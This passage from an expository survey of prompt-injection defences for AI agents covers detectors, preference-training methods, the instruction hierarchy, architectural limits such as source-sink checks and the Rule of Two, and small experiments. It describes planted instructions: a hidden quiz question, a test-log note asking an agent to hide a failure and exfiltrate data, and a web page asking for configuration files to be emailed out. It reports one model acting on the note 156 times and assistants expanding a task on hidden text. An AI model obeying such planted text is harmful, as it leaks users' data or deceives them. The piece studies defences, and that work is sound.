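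| A detector of injections | 41.2% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Task Shield | 73.2% | 69.8% | 2.1% |

Task Shield stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing the amount of useful work, although simply repeating the user's request got more done when nobody was attacking. Its main drawback was that it was slow. In the messaging tasks with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it raised the median conversation time from 6 seconds to 63. Checking only what the tools returned took 19 seconds but let through 4.8% of attacks, compared with 1.0% for the full version.

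These results provide little evidence about setup guides and to-do lists. Li and colleagues found that AgentDojo contains few helpful third-party instructions, and that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. A defence can therefore score well on the benchmark by treating every instruction the agent finds as untrusted.

The rule also has a gap when the user asks an agent to follow a list. Feiran Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who says "Complete my to-do list tasks", where the list says to pay the electricity bill and buy groceries. The rule correctly counts both items as contributing to the user's goal, but it would also count any item an intruder had added, because the goal is to do whatever the list contains. The low threshold also makes it easier for attacks disguised as a step in the user's task to succeed, since any score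 above 0 is enough.

Later work suggests that checking actions against the user's task can still work when attackers adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. They then ran six kinds of adaptive attack on two small models. Every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%.

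### AlignSentinel

Many detectors treat any instruction in a tool's output as a sign of attack. *AlignSentinel* (Yuqi Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts inputs into three classes. In one example, a user asks an agent about promotions on fashion items at an online shop.

| Class | What the tool's output contains |
|---|---|
| No instruction | A 20% discount and free shipping vouchers |
| Aligned instruction | The same offers, with advice to check product pages for discount codes |
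| Misaligned instruction | The same offers, with a request to reveal expensive items on other people's wish lists |

AlignSentinel uses a model's attention weights rather than its written judgment. These weights are numbers that govern how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. The model has many attention heads arranged in layers, and each head produces its own weights.

1. AlignSentinel pairs every token in the tool's output with every token in the user's request, and records the weight each head gives that pair.
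2. A small neural network condenses each pair's weights into a shorter list of numbers.
3. AlignSentinel averages these lists over all the pairs, so that long and short texts produce a result of the same size.
4. Another small network uses the average to choose one of the three classes.

The method works because attention from a tool's output to the user's request tends to be weaker when the output contains a misaligned instruction. A simpler version averages the raw attention weights first and is usually less accurate.

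To train and test the classifier, the researchers used GPT-4o to generate ten agents in each of eight fields, such as coding and shopping. They trained on eight agents per field and tested on the other two. With the model Qwen3-8B and attacks in tool output, the fuller version missed at most 1% of misaligned instructions in any field, and its false-alarm rate rounded to zero in all eight. An older detector, DataSentinel, flagged up to 48% of the harmless inputs in a field.

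Errors increased on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark developed by others. The fuller version wrongly flagged between 0 and 6% of harmless inputs, depending on the model, and missed up to 5% of attacks. The simpler version wrongly flagged up to 15% of harmless inputs. The harmless inputs in this benchmark are the easier kind to classify because they contain no instructions.

Yuqi Jia and colleagues also tuned attacks to evade the detector. The share it missed rose from zero to between 5 and 8%, but the tuned attacks succeeded less often against an undefended model, at 17 to 20%, down from 41 to 49%. The search ran for only 50 steps per attack, so an attacker who searched for longer might do better.

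AlignSentinel needs access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The researchers also measured only how well it sorts inputs, so we don't know how many tasks an agent would complete with it in place.

### The sixth question on the quiz

James Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a case that is harder to judge. He prepared two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five questions and an optional challenge. The second version also contained text that software extracts but a reader never sees, including a sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation.

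The hidden text also told any AI solving the quiz to identify its maker and version, and it contained a request for a cryptographic signature and a line from *The Shining*. Howard gave each file to Claude and to Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

With the first file, both assistants answered the five questions and the challenge. With the second, both also correctly solved the sixth question. Claude said that the question was not on the printed page and that it had included the question for completeness. Codex acknowledged that the question was hidden and wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. Neither assistant reproduced the line from the film, complied with the signing request, or visibly answered the question about its identity.

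There is a good case that nothing went wrong. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, the extra answer was correct, and both assistants said where the question had come from. Invisible text in a PDF often has a legitimate purpose, such as making the document searchable or accessible to screen readers. An agent that discarded all of it would sometimes lose part of the document.

Howard objects that the user authorised answers to the quiz, and invisible text had enlarged the job. Feiran Jia and colleagues make a similar argument about a restaurant menu with a request in its footer for the recipe and cost of every dish, when the user wanted one recipe. The extra work costs money and may reveal information, and users can no longer predict what the agent will do.

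Whether an extra answer is harmless also depends on who the user is. A teacher writing an answer key can easily delete it, but a student who hands it in reveals that software read the quiz. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) reports on a history professor who used a hidden prompt to catch students using AI, which turned the assistant's output into evidence against its own user.

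The sixth answer was therefore a small failure. Both assistants noticed the discrepancy but settled it themselves. They could have answered the five visible questions, mentioned the hidden one and let the user decide, which would have suited both the teacher and the student. Task Shield might well have allowed the extra answer, because solving a problem in the file contributes to a complete answer sheet. Its rule is better at catching instructions unrelated to the task than instructions that expand it.

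Howard ran each assistant once on each file, so his results show that this can happen but not how often.

### One real alarm in about a thousand

Suppose that one page in 100,000 is hostile, roughly the rate in the web crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The detector figures are assumptions, and many real detectors do worse.

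Of 10 million pages, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 clean pages, or 99,999. Of the 100,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 1,050.

An agent that read 1,000 pages a day would raise about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every three and a half months. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all of them would be right only once in about 1,000 alarms. The false alarm rate and the share of pages that are hostile matter far more. The table holds the detection rate at 95% and varies these two figures.

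| Hostile share of pages | Alarms that are real, if 1% of clean pages are flagged | If 0.1% are flagged | If 0.01% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 48.7% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |

The same detector could therefore be a nuisance for an agent that browses the web but useful for one that screens job applications, if one application in 100 contained an attack.

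False-alarm rates measured in a laboratory may not hold in real use. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines detectors that read a model's internal activity. In the standard test data, attacks tend to appear at particular points in the conversation, so a detector can score well by learning those positions. Harmless text in the same positions then triggers it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that detectors also over-block harmless prompts on security-related subjects, which is a problem for anyone using an agent to read about prompt injection.

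### What suspicion costs

A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a second, more careful check, but much more if the software throws the page away. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives the example of a 50-page financial report discarded because of one planted sentence. The user loses the report even though the alarm was correct.

Li and colleagues tested how ten defences affect agents on 60 tasks, each of which includes a helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. When nobody was attacking, three commercial models completed 52 to 60% of the tasks without a defence and at most 2% with a filter called ProtectAI. Under another defence, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed no tasks.

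Another filter, PromptGuard2, discards a tool's whole output when it detects an injection. With this filter, GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks when not under attack but only 21% under attack. Without a filter, it completed 56% under attack. An attacker who wanted to stop the agent from working could have done so by triggering the filter.

These losses are probably larger than users would see in practice. The agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them not to, so that the tasks would finish. A deployed agent could still ask for confirmation. The models tested were also old.

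Some checks interfere much less. *LivePI* (2026) describes a defence that sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review during ordinary tasks and blocked one. *AgentTracer* (2026), a tool for tracing injections through an agent's records, wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as departures from the user's intent. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 20-step task would have a 51% chance of at least one false mark. Before attributing a marked step to an injection, *AgentTracer* also looks for a path leading back to outside content.

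If a person takes one minute to deal with each alarm, and one alarm in 1,050 is real, finding each real attack takes roughly 17.5 hours. That time may be well spent if the attack would have exposed a company's personnel records, but it is wasted if the attack would have made the agent print random numbers, as the most common injection in the crawl was meant to do. An agent should therefore be far more suspicious before it sends a file or a payment than before it summarises a page.

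Anyone who demands perfect resistance to attacks should also say how much work the agent must still get done. He et al. require a defence to stop the attacker's task, complete the user's task during an attack, and preserve ordinary performance without one. An agent can meet the first requirement by doing nothing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof implies that when an agent cannot verify claims, every reduction in successful attacks comes with blocking some honest requests.

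Better information about what the user wants can help an agent refuse more improper requests without refusing many more legitimate ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle a colleague's requests without saying what was off limits, and the colleague then asked for something outside the agreed scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases when it had seen no earlier requests, and in 7.0% after it had seen between one and ten legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Both models still carried out more than 90% of in-scope requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who can shape the early exchanges could teach the agent the wrong limits.

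## Resistance in the model and limits around it

A developer who wants to stop an email agent from giving away a personnel file can train the model to ignore strangers who ask for it. The developer can also assume that a stranger will eventually fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that the agent cannot send the file without the user's approval. Most companies do some of both, but people disagree about which approach users should depend on.

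### Teaching a model which answer to prefer

Early training defences taught a model to give the right answer even when the prompt contained an injection. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) explain in *SecAlign* that this worked poorly because a language model has so many possible answers that making the right one more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely. Their method, also called SecAlign, uses *preference optimisation*, which trains the model to favour a good answer over a bad answer to the same prompt.

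A program can make the training examples without any human judgment:

1. It takes an ordinary request from a public collection, such as one for a Python function that determines whether a number is prime.
2. It adds an instruction from another example to the accompanying text, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist.
3. It records the Python function as the good answer and the answer about dinosaurs as the bad one.

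Let P(good) and P(bad) be the probabilities that the model in training gives each answer, and let P₀ stand for the same probabilities in the original model. Training increases this margin:

log [P(good) / P₀(good)] − log [P(bad) / P₀(bad)]

The comparison with the original model keeps the new one from drifting so far that it loses other abilities.

On two small open models, this training cut the success rate of the best attacks from 89% to 1% and from 97% to 8%. With an earlier method that trained only on good answers, the rates were 27% and 45%. The attackers could inspect the models' internal workings, which real attackers usually can't. But they only had to make a model print a particular word, and the models weren't working as agents.

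When researchers applied SecAlign to a larger model doing AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, the share of tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. *Meta-SecAlign* traces much of the problem to where SecAlign put the injections in its training examples. They were always at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt that was often the user's own request, and the model returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts about half the injections at the beginning, and uses the model's own earlier answers as examples instead of an outdated model's. The large model then completed 84.5% of the tasks. Only that model improved on its original score, and three others lost one or two percentage points.

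Meta-SecAlign is the defence that Nasr and colleagues broke 96% of the time once they adapted their attacks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for its weakness. The first is the use of P₀ in the margin above, which measures the trained model against the original model's answers to prompts containing the injection. The original model is easy to fool, so those answers are a poor standard. To use invented figures, suppose the original model gives the bad answer 80% of the time with the injection and 0.01% of the time without it. A trained model that gives the bad answer 1% of the time is 80 times better than the original with the injection, but still 100 times worse than the original without it. SecPO uses the original's answers without the injection as its standard, so the model has to improve much more before the training pressure eases off.

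The other reason is that Meta-SecAlign trained only on weak, fixed attacks. For SecPO, an attacking model generated eight versions of each injection, kept the best and repeated this 30 times while the target was still in training. Training a small model this way took 18 hours on 16 specialised chips. Training a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B, on the same stored attacks then took seven hours.

| Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
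|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Scenarios broken within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Successful attacks that resembled the user's task | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |
| Tasks completed that involve helpful found instructions | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

The third row uses the search method of Nasr and colleagues on 80 scenarios, so SecPO failed in seven of them. The last row is from Li and colleagues' test, in which agents have to act on instructions they find. SecPO did as well there as the undefended model, so it had evidently not learned to ignore everything it read. But SecPO assumes that somebody has already told the agent which text to trust, and the researchers leave out cases where the agent has to work that out for itself.

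### Ranking the sources of instructions

SecPO divides text into trusted and untrusted. OpenAI trains its models on the *instruction hierarchy*, which, like the ranking in Codex, has more levels and puts tool output at the bottom. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict.

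*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule exactly. The set of acceptable responses starts as all possible responses. Each source, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, narrows the set to the responses that follow its instruction. An instruction that would leave no responses is ignored, and the set stays as it was.

Taken literally, this rule would not stop the Radware email, because the email's instruction does not conflict with the user's. An agent could submit the employee's details and still write the user's report. But the training seems to teach more than the rule, because it raised a small OpenAI model's score on a set of fixed agent injections from 44% to 100%.

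The training tasks are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so that a short program can mark the answers. An attacking model writes a conflicting message and revises it several times against the model in training. Some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them. Without those tasks, the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

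Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks of this sort, with a bonus for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Having a second copy of the model check each response for violations reduced this to 7.1%. The attackers made more attempts per task against the trained model, so it was harder to break than the percentages suggest. But they were trying to make the model break rules about PINs and forbidden words, not to hijack an agent. The training also made the model worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

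### Whether training can finish the job

In an August 2025 passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier writes that nobody knows how to defend against prompt injection and that any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable. He calls it "an existential problem" that most developers are pretending isn't there.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre raises a more lasting objection. He lists training among several approaches that try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He expects some risk to remain permanently, so he wants designers to focus mainly on limits that do not depend on a language model. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

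His argument shows that nothing inside a language model guarantees the separation, but it doesn't rule out a model learning to keep the two apart nearly all the time. People have no separate channel for instructions either, and most can read a letter from a swindler without obeying it. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human worker would, but adds that relying on this would not always be feasible or worth the cost. Meta says its limits on agents are necessary only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

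SecPO's results are the best recent evidence for the optimists, but earlier results of this kind are reason for caution. In 2024, SecAlign's low attack rates led its developers to suggest that models secure against injection might be possible. Its improved successor then failed against almost every adapted attack. *Meta-SecAlign* now states that the problem is not solved, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent failures and defences, finds partial risk reduction but no general solution. Schneier's verdict still holds if "secure" means that a determined attacker cannot get through. Reducing failures from 63 to seven in 80 scenarios is a great improvement, but an attacker who can choose the scenario can still exploit the remaining seven.

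### From source to sink

OpenAI borrows *source-sink analysis* from older security work. A source is any way an attacker can influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to an outsider. An attack needs both, so a designer can prevent it by blocking the path between them, even if the hostile text has completely misled the model. For the Radware email, the source was the inbox and the sink was the ability to open a web address.

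Opening a web address is a sink, meaning an action that can leak data, because the site's owner can read the whole address in the site's records, including any private details attached to it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites would not prevent this, because many of them forward visitors elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

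OpenAI's check, called Safe Url, tests whether the exact address was already public. A separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records the addresses it finds. The agent can open any address on that record immediately. An address that someone has just made up to carry a user's secret will not be there. In that case, ChatGPT either looks for another way to do the task or shows the user the information and asks for permission.

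OpenAI's posts give no figures for how many leaks Safe Url stops or how often it interrupts people unnecessarily. Some interruptions are unavoidable because, according to an OpenAI help page, users must confirm every link to a website that has opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI.

Safe Url's guarantee is also narrow, because it prevents an agent from quietly leaking data through a URL but doesn't ensure that a page's contents are true. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses ways a small amount of information could still leak. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check, and that a new feature built without it would be unprotected.

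### The customer-service comparison

OpenAI justifies these limits by comparing an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds. The worker gives refunds and gift cards for problems like late deliveries or damaged goods. One customer falsely claims that an earlier refund never arrived, and another threatens harm unless the worker pays. The employer gives its staff rules but expects customers to mislead them sometimes, so its computer system enforces the cap and flags emails that look like phishing.

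The comparison with a shop assistant supports much of the case against the excuse "an attacker made it do that". A shop that let any assistant refund any sum could hardly blame a dishonest customer for the whole loss, since shops should expect some customers to be dishonest. The comparison also supports training the model to resist attacks. Employers who set a refund limit still teach their staff to recognise fraud, and they would not keep an assistant who gave the maximum to everyone who asked.

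Caps don't work for harms that can't be measured in amounts. A company can cap a refund at 50 dollars, but it can't cap the disclosure of a personnel file in the same way, because the first disclosure may do all the damage. It can only keep the file out of the agent's reach or require approval.

Human staff also differ from one another, so a story that fools one employee may fail with the next, who may warn the rest. The same story may fool every copy of a model, because the copies share their weaknesses. If 10,000 people used it to claim 50 dollars each, the company would lose 500,000 dollars without any agent exceeding its limit. The company would therefore also need a cap on the total paid out by all its agents.

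Support workers can usually tell a customer from a manager because customers telephone or write to a public address, while the manager works nearby. An agent receives messages from both in one prompt, which makes it easier for a customer to pose as the manager. A support worker's job is also narrow, so its limits are easy to write down. It is much harder to say in advance what an assistant assigned to "manage my email" should never do.

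### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this kind of analysis into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to a stranger.

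| What the assistant gives up | How it would then work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Help with real mail |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unsupervised replies to new people |

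Meta's post contains no test results because the rule is a way of comparing designs. The last column lists what an email assistant gives up to follow the rule, and the loss is large in every row. A research assistant that browses the web without access to the user's accounts or personal files gives up much less.

An agent can also change its configuration partway through a task. For example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. A designer would still have to make sure that an instruction the agent picked up on the web could not do damage once the agent could read those files.

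Meta warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and the rule does not cover lesser effects of injection, such as false information in the agent's answer. The rule also protects the agent's owner better than other people. If an agent reads hostile pages and can communicate freely, somebody could use it to harass a stranger even if it has no access to secrets.

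### Planning without reading

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. David C counts it among the first major attempts to deal with prompt injection through design. It separates the part of the agent that plans from text that might corrupt the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes it as a refinement of Willison's idea of using two language models. One plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. The other reads untrusted text but cannot call tools, and returns only values.

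Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that came by email. The planning model produces a plan to find the email, have the reading model extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, only the reading model receives it, and that model cannot forward anything.

The attacker could still put their own account number on the invoice. The plan would then run as the user intended but send the money to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore adds *information-flow control*, in which the software labels each piece of data with its origin and passes it to a sensitive tool only if that origin is allowed. For example, the software could block a payment to an account number that came from an email but allow one to a number from the user's address book.

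*The LLMbda Calculus* cites strong reported results on AgentDojo for CaMeL and a related system, FIDES. FIDES lets designers make an exception for very small values, such as a yes or a no, on the grounds that their influence is limited. Its developers left the exception off in their own tests. A designer might do the same because a false "yes" can be enough to cause harm. In the refund email that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagined, a false "yes" to whether the department head has approved the refund is enough to get the money.

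The main drawback of separation is that the planner cannot respond freely to what the agent finds. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that isolating outside content makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources and complicates the system. If the plumber's email says that the invoice is now on a website that requires a login, a plan fixed in advance has no step for retrieving it. This limitation helps explain why fixed-plan agents completed none of the tasks that Li and colleagues gave them.

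Some outside checks seem to reduce an agent's usefulness much less. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a program that treats the agent as untrusted and inspects each tool call before it runs. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent what was wrong and gives it one chance to correct itself. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and usefulness fell by 1.45% on average. However, most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also started with attack success rates near zero.

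### A delivery note and a page about bins

Two small experiments from autumn 2026 show the model's resistance and the limits around it separately. For *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) built an agent that reads the results of automated software tests and posts a summary for the programmers. His test page listed customers' orders, including one with a delivery note that was too long for the space. This made the test fail, and the error message quoted the whole note.

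The note began as a delivery instruction, followed by text addressed to the AI. This text described the failure as a known fault that the summary should leave out. It also included requests for the agent to send details of the failure to an outside address, run tools it didn't need, and put a link containing the run's data at the top of its summary.

Mikhalev tried three open models in 55 runs during November. One acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages (single readings of the results), and the other two did so in 12 and 9. Every attempt failed because the agent had no passwords for the testing service, the chat system or the servers, and could only read the run through one restricted channel and post once through another.

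The two more resistant models still copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote, which could pass the instructions on to another agent that reads the summaries. Mikhalev also points out that only two of the five kinds of harm such a note can cause need a network connection. For example, an agent that hides a failed test can get faulty software released without sending anything outside.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested the system of agents he runs at home. He published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI readers. Most were invisible to human visitors, and one was a visible note. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outsider, start another agent, and tell him that a £52 subscription was free.

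Two of the six instructions, in a code comment and an image description, never reached a model because the software that extracts a page's text left them out. The other four arrived looking like ordinary page text. Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a set-up like that of his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the right prices, reported the four instructions as untrusted and obeyed none of them. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

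Three attempts are too few to say much about the model. A model that failed on a third of such pages would still pass all three about 30% of the time. Saxton doesn't rely on the result either, writing that "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". In his system, once an agent has read a web page, a separate program blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run. This requires a short check before every tool call. The rule would presumably also stop an agent from looking up the collection day and then adding it to a calendar in the same run.

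Saxton's limits had nothing to do in his test because the model resisted, whereas Mikhalev's had to stop one model over and over again.

### If the limits hold, does the model matter?

The most obedient of Mikhalev's models tried 156 times to do what the note asked and did no damage outside the system. If good limits can make such a model safe, a company might reasonably stop caring how easy the model is to fool. Resistance to manipulation would then matter little to whether people can rely on an agent.

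When a program can recognise a dangerous action exactly, such as a payment to an unknown account, a fixed limit on that action is better than any amount of training the model. If it is programmed correctly, the limit also holds against an attacker who keeps trying. A company could also reasonably use an easily fooled model for a job where none of its actions could do much harm.

But limits also prevent agents from doing some of the things people want them to do. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, by a browser security specialist at Microsoft, gives the example of asking an agent to book a restaurant, order flowers and email a reminder to the user's wife. An agent without access to the user's accounts and data can do none of this. *AgentVisor*'s results suggest that the loss can be small when a program checks each action and the agent keeps its ability to act. However, the program has to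 judge whether each action fits the task, so some of the work of resisting manipulation moves from the agent to the program.

Limits also cannot stop an agent from doing its permitted job badly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there. In one SecPO test case, the user asked an agent to diagnose a patient, and planted text included an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The model trained with Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong diagnosis, while the model trained with SecPO did not. Restrictions on payments, files or web addresses would not have prevented this, because the agent's task was to give a diagnosis. A biased job recommendation, a hidden test failure and an undeserved refund below the cap are similar harms. A second source of information might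 expose some of them, but otherwise the user depends on the model to resist the planted instructions.

A resistant model also makes limits work better when a person helps enforce them. Suppose a supervisor had reviewed each blocked action in Mikhalev's test and wrongly approved one in 50. The most obedient model's 156 attempts would have led to about three wrong approvals, while the most resistant model's nine would probably have led to none. With the resistant model, the supervisor would also have had far fewer warnings to read, and so less reason to stop reading them.

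Companies have reasons to loosen the limits as agents become more useful. According to text/plain, each AI company fears that a less cautious rival will win the market with a more powerful agent. Meta expects some popular uses not to fit its rule, such as an agent that works in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes other AI agents will eventually take over some of the approvals. But an overseeing agent that reads the refund email to decide whether the payment is justified can be deceived by the same lie, so its developers would have to train it to resist manipulation too.
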